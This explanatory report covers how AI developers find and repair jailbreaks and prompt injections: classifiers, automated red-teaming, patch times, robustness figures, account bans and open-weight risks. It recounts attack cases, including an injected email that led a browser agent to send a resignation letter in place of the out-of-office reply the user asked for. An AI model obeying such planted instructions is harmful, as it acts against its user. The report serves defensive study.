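Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented example of a safeguard designed to be replaced. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of what the system should allow and block. A language model uses the list to generate examples of harmful and harmless conversations in many styles and languages, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples. To change what the classifiers block, the company can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

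Anthropic tested a prototype with a bounty programme that gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a jailbreak as universal only if the guarded model answered all ten in detail. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to win up to $15,000. NeuronFeed reports that none of them found a universal jailbreak. In a later account of its bounty testing, Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak.

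Further testing revealed two classes of attack that got past this first generation. Cunningham and colleagues described the successor in January 2026, about a year after the original. It is more robust and adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the original. It also flags harmless requests much less often, which gives Anthropic more room for later patches that each flag a few more.

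A targeted repair can be much faster than a year-long full redesign. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic trained a classifier in at most 19 days, the length of the model's suspension. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), those days included two weeks of negotiations in Washington, so the technical work may have taken less time.

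Anthropic can also broaden a classifier before anyone finds a gap. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to harmless, and sets the classifier to block some requests that are probably safe. Anthropic calls these blocked requests a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. In the earlier patching illustration, a larger margin would lower r, the chance that an attacker returns with a working variant, because the classifier would be more likely to block slightly changed versions of a blocked request.

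Anthropic expects the safety margin to block a large fraction of honest users' low-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and some harmless ones. The company sends requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so that users still get an answer. When Fortune (2026) asked about classifiers that limit the use of Fable 5 for AI development, Anthropic warned that users might experience more false positives as it refined the classifiers in response to new threats.

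With several reports to handle at once, a developer also has to decide which jailbreak to repair first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks, from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for four features of a jailbreak:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

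A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores 0 overall. A jailbreak's severity can therefore fall as other tools catch up, even if nobody fixes it. Reviewers can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to patch, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak. Combinations matter when an attacker has a library of jailbreaks, because several that look minor separately may be serious together.

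### OpenAI's loop for its browser agent

OpenAI updates the model as well as the classifiers around it. ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can read pages, click and type for its user. An attacker can put a prompt injection in almost anything the agent reads, such as an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company looks for these attacks and fixes the agent.

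1. An attacking model, trained by reinforcement learning like the later GPT-Red, proposes an injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, often several times.
3. When the attacking model finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed.
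4. Staff also study the records for weaknesses outside the model, such as gaps in monitoring or in the safety instructions that the agent receives.
5. OpenAI releases the new version to all users.

In one example, the attacking model planted an email that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation letter instead. Other attacks led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI found some strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

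The attacking model has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to users. If it finds an attack class before anyone uses it, the patch time is effectively zero. However, OpenAI does not say how many days passed between finding the new class and releasing the retrained agent, or how often the new agent resists later attacks. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the loop is faster than a determined attacker.

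OpenAI can also add techniques it sees real attackers use to the loop, imitate them, and change its defences. This is worthwhile only if attackers are likely to use the same techniques again, so the company evidently expects some reuse. The tests by AISI, FAR.AI and 0DIN show that methods can carry over from one model to another, but not how often criminals reuse them. To measure that, a provider would have to follow accounts over time and check whether a pretext that worked once is used again for new goals.

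OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and does not expect anyone to solve it completely. It therefore advises users to limit the damage a successful attack could do, for example by keeping the agent logged out of websites when the task allows it. The agent also asks for confirmation before some important actions, such as sending an email. These precautions can help against attacks that OpenAI has not yet found.

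### Published repair times

A few companies and news outlets have published how long reported weaknesses took to repair. In the fastest case, OpenAI repaired two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, within one business day. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, found the flaws. They looked useless to an attacker at first because other protections blocked their use, but CAISI then combined them with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites.

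In August 2025 the security company Aurascape reported a different flaw, in the temporary computers that ChatGPT uses for some tasks. OpenAI confirmed it the same day and repaired it within two weeks. In June 2026 another company, Zenity, reported an attack called AgentForger, in which a hidden agent carried out an attacker's emailed instructions using accounts the victim had already connected. SecurityWeek reports that the repair took three days, but the dates it gives for disclosure and repair are four days apart.

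| Weakness | Time from report to repair |
|---|---|
| Software flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | One business day |
| AgentForger, 2026 | Three or four days |
| Flaw in ChatGPT's temporary computers, 2025 | Up to two weeks |
| Jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, 2026 | Up to 19 days |
| New class of prompt injections in ChatGPT Atlas, 2025 | Not published |

Companies chose to publicise these cases, usually to show how well they had responded, so typical repair times are probably longer. The fastest repair was to ordinary software, where engineers can find the faulty code and change it. A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code, so the developer has to retrain and retest the model.

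All the published times are measured from a report, so they leave out any earlier use of the weakness. Anthropic can check for earlier use to some extent, because it keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. But an attack that began before those 30 days would look newer than it was, and the software attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied lasted far longer than that on average.

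One day and two weeks are close to the two patch times in the earlier illustration, where attackers who kept returning with variants had a working attack only occasionally under the faster patch time and nearly always under the slower one. Companies have not published how often attackers return with variants, but OpenAI's work with AISI suggests that skilled testers can do so often.

From May to August 2025, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI changed its software or policy enforcement in response to some reports and retrained its classifiers in response to others. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger, but its testers could still find universal jailbreaks using sophisticated techniques.

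### Robustness in autumn 2026

OpenAI's newer models resist the company's own attacks much better than earlier ones did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections in third-party material, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an attacker would need about 18 times as many attempts for each success. Astra also resisted 99.99% of attacks by users trying to override the developer's instructions.

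OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to defeat its earlier models, so the earlier models were bound to do badly on it. Choosing prompts this way may explain part of Astra's large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in refusing cyberattack jailbreaks.

Half the prompts in the fixed test set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. In a separate test, attackers could change their approach over several turns, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. These attackers were also new to the model and quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than its predecessors, which suggests its training taught it more than how to recognise particular attacks.

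Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides figures from outside the companies that develop the models. Gray Swan runs public red teaming competitions and tests new models with attacks from them. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts would be 51% on the OpenAI model and 95% on Google's. Real attempts are not independent, because some attacks and requests work much better than others, so the fifty-attempt figures are only a rough guide.

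OpenAI has also committed to finding new attacks after release. Before launching GPT-5.6, it used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. It promised to continue the search during deployment and to reproduce, fix and retest the jailbreaks that people report. For Astra, OpenAI described an around-the-clock rapid-response programme. Its tests with jailbreaks from earlier periods should also make old strategies harder to reuse.

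New models now come out so often that safety training has less time to become outdated. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. But at the rate assumed in the earlier illustration, a new attack would very probably appear even in two and a half months without patches.

### Bans and monitoring across conversations

An attacker usually fails many times before finding something that works, and a provider can use those failures to identify the attacker. During AISI's tests in 2025, OpenAI turned off its system for banning accounts so that the testers could continue. Near the end of the testing, developing a universal jailbreak triggered many warnings. OpenAI concluded that an ordinary user who tried the same thing would probably attract attention and eventually lose the account.

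Bans therefore make it harder for attackers to learn, even if they do not stop a finished attack. If a provider detected half of all harmful attempts and banned an account after 20 detections (both figures are invented), each account would last about 40 attempts. MemoAttack made 6,809 attempts while building and using its library, which would require about 170 accounts. An attacker who had the finished library and needed 11 attempts per goal, as MemoAttack did by the end, could achieve three or four goals per account.

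Monitoring several conversations together can catch a harmful project that someone has split into harmless-looking requests. For Astra, OpenAI gave its monitoring systems more context about high-risk users. The model also refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. This should also make it harder for attackers to learn, because the owner of a marked account is practising against a stricter model than other users have, and the results are a less reliable guide to what would work from a new account.

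Companies have to balance these measures against privacy and legitimate research. Anthropic acknowledged that keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days hurt its relationship with customers. Security researchers also make requests that look like attacks, so Anthropic and OpenAI both have ways to give trusted users more access. OpenAI lists trust-based access, enforcement against individual users and conversation monitoring as separate safeguards for GPT-5.5.

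An attacker can open many accounts or share the work among several people, and can practise on a model that requires no account.

### Models that nobody can patch

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The developer can release a safer version later but cannot change or recall the copies people already have, so the safety training in those copies stays static. People who run these copies don't have to use any classifiers, and no provider can see their requests or ban them.

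An attacker who has a model's weights has little need for a library of jailbreaks. AISI notes that basic techniques can remove the model's trained refusals with few resources. The model then answers harmful requests written in ordinary language. According to Davies, open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, though some closed models with weak safeguards take about as little time to break.

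A developer can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data, because a jailbreak can't draw out knowledge that the model never acquired. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering was effective in open-weight models that work with proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. An attacker might be able to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the model on the missing material, but would need to obtain that material and know how to use it, which is harder than removing a refusal.

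Open-weight models also limit how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a particular capability from attackers. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, performed about as well on cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who can't jailbreak a closed model may be able to wait a few months and download an open-weight model with similar skills.

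That delay is still valuable because it gives defenders time to prepare before a capability becomes widely available, which AISI calls an adaptation buffer. If the capability is useful for cyberattacks, software companies can use the closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything comparable. To protect this buffer, a safeguard on the closed model has to last for most of those four to seven months, and the developer has to start again with each more capable model.
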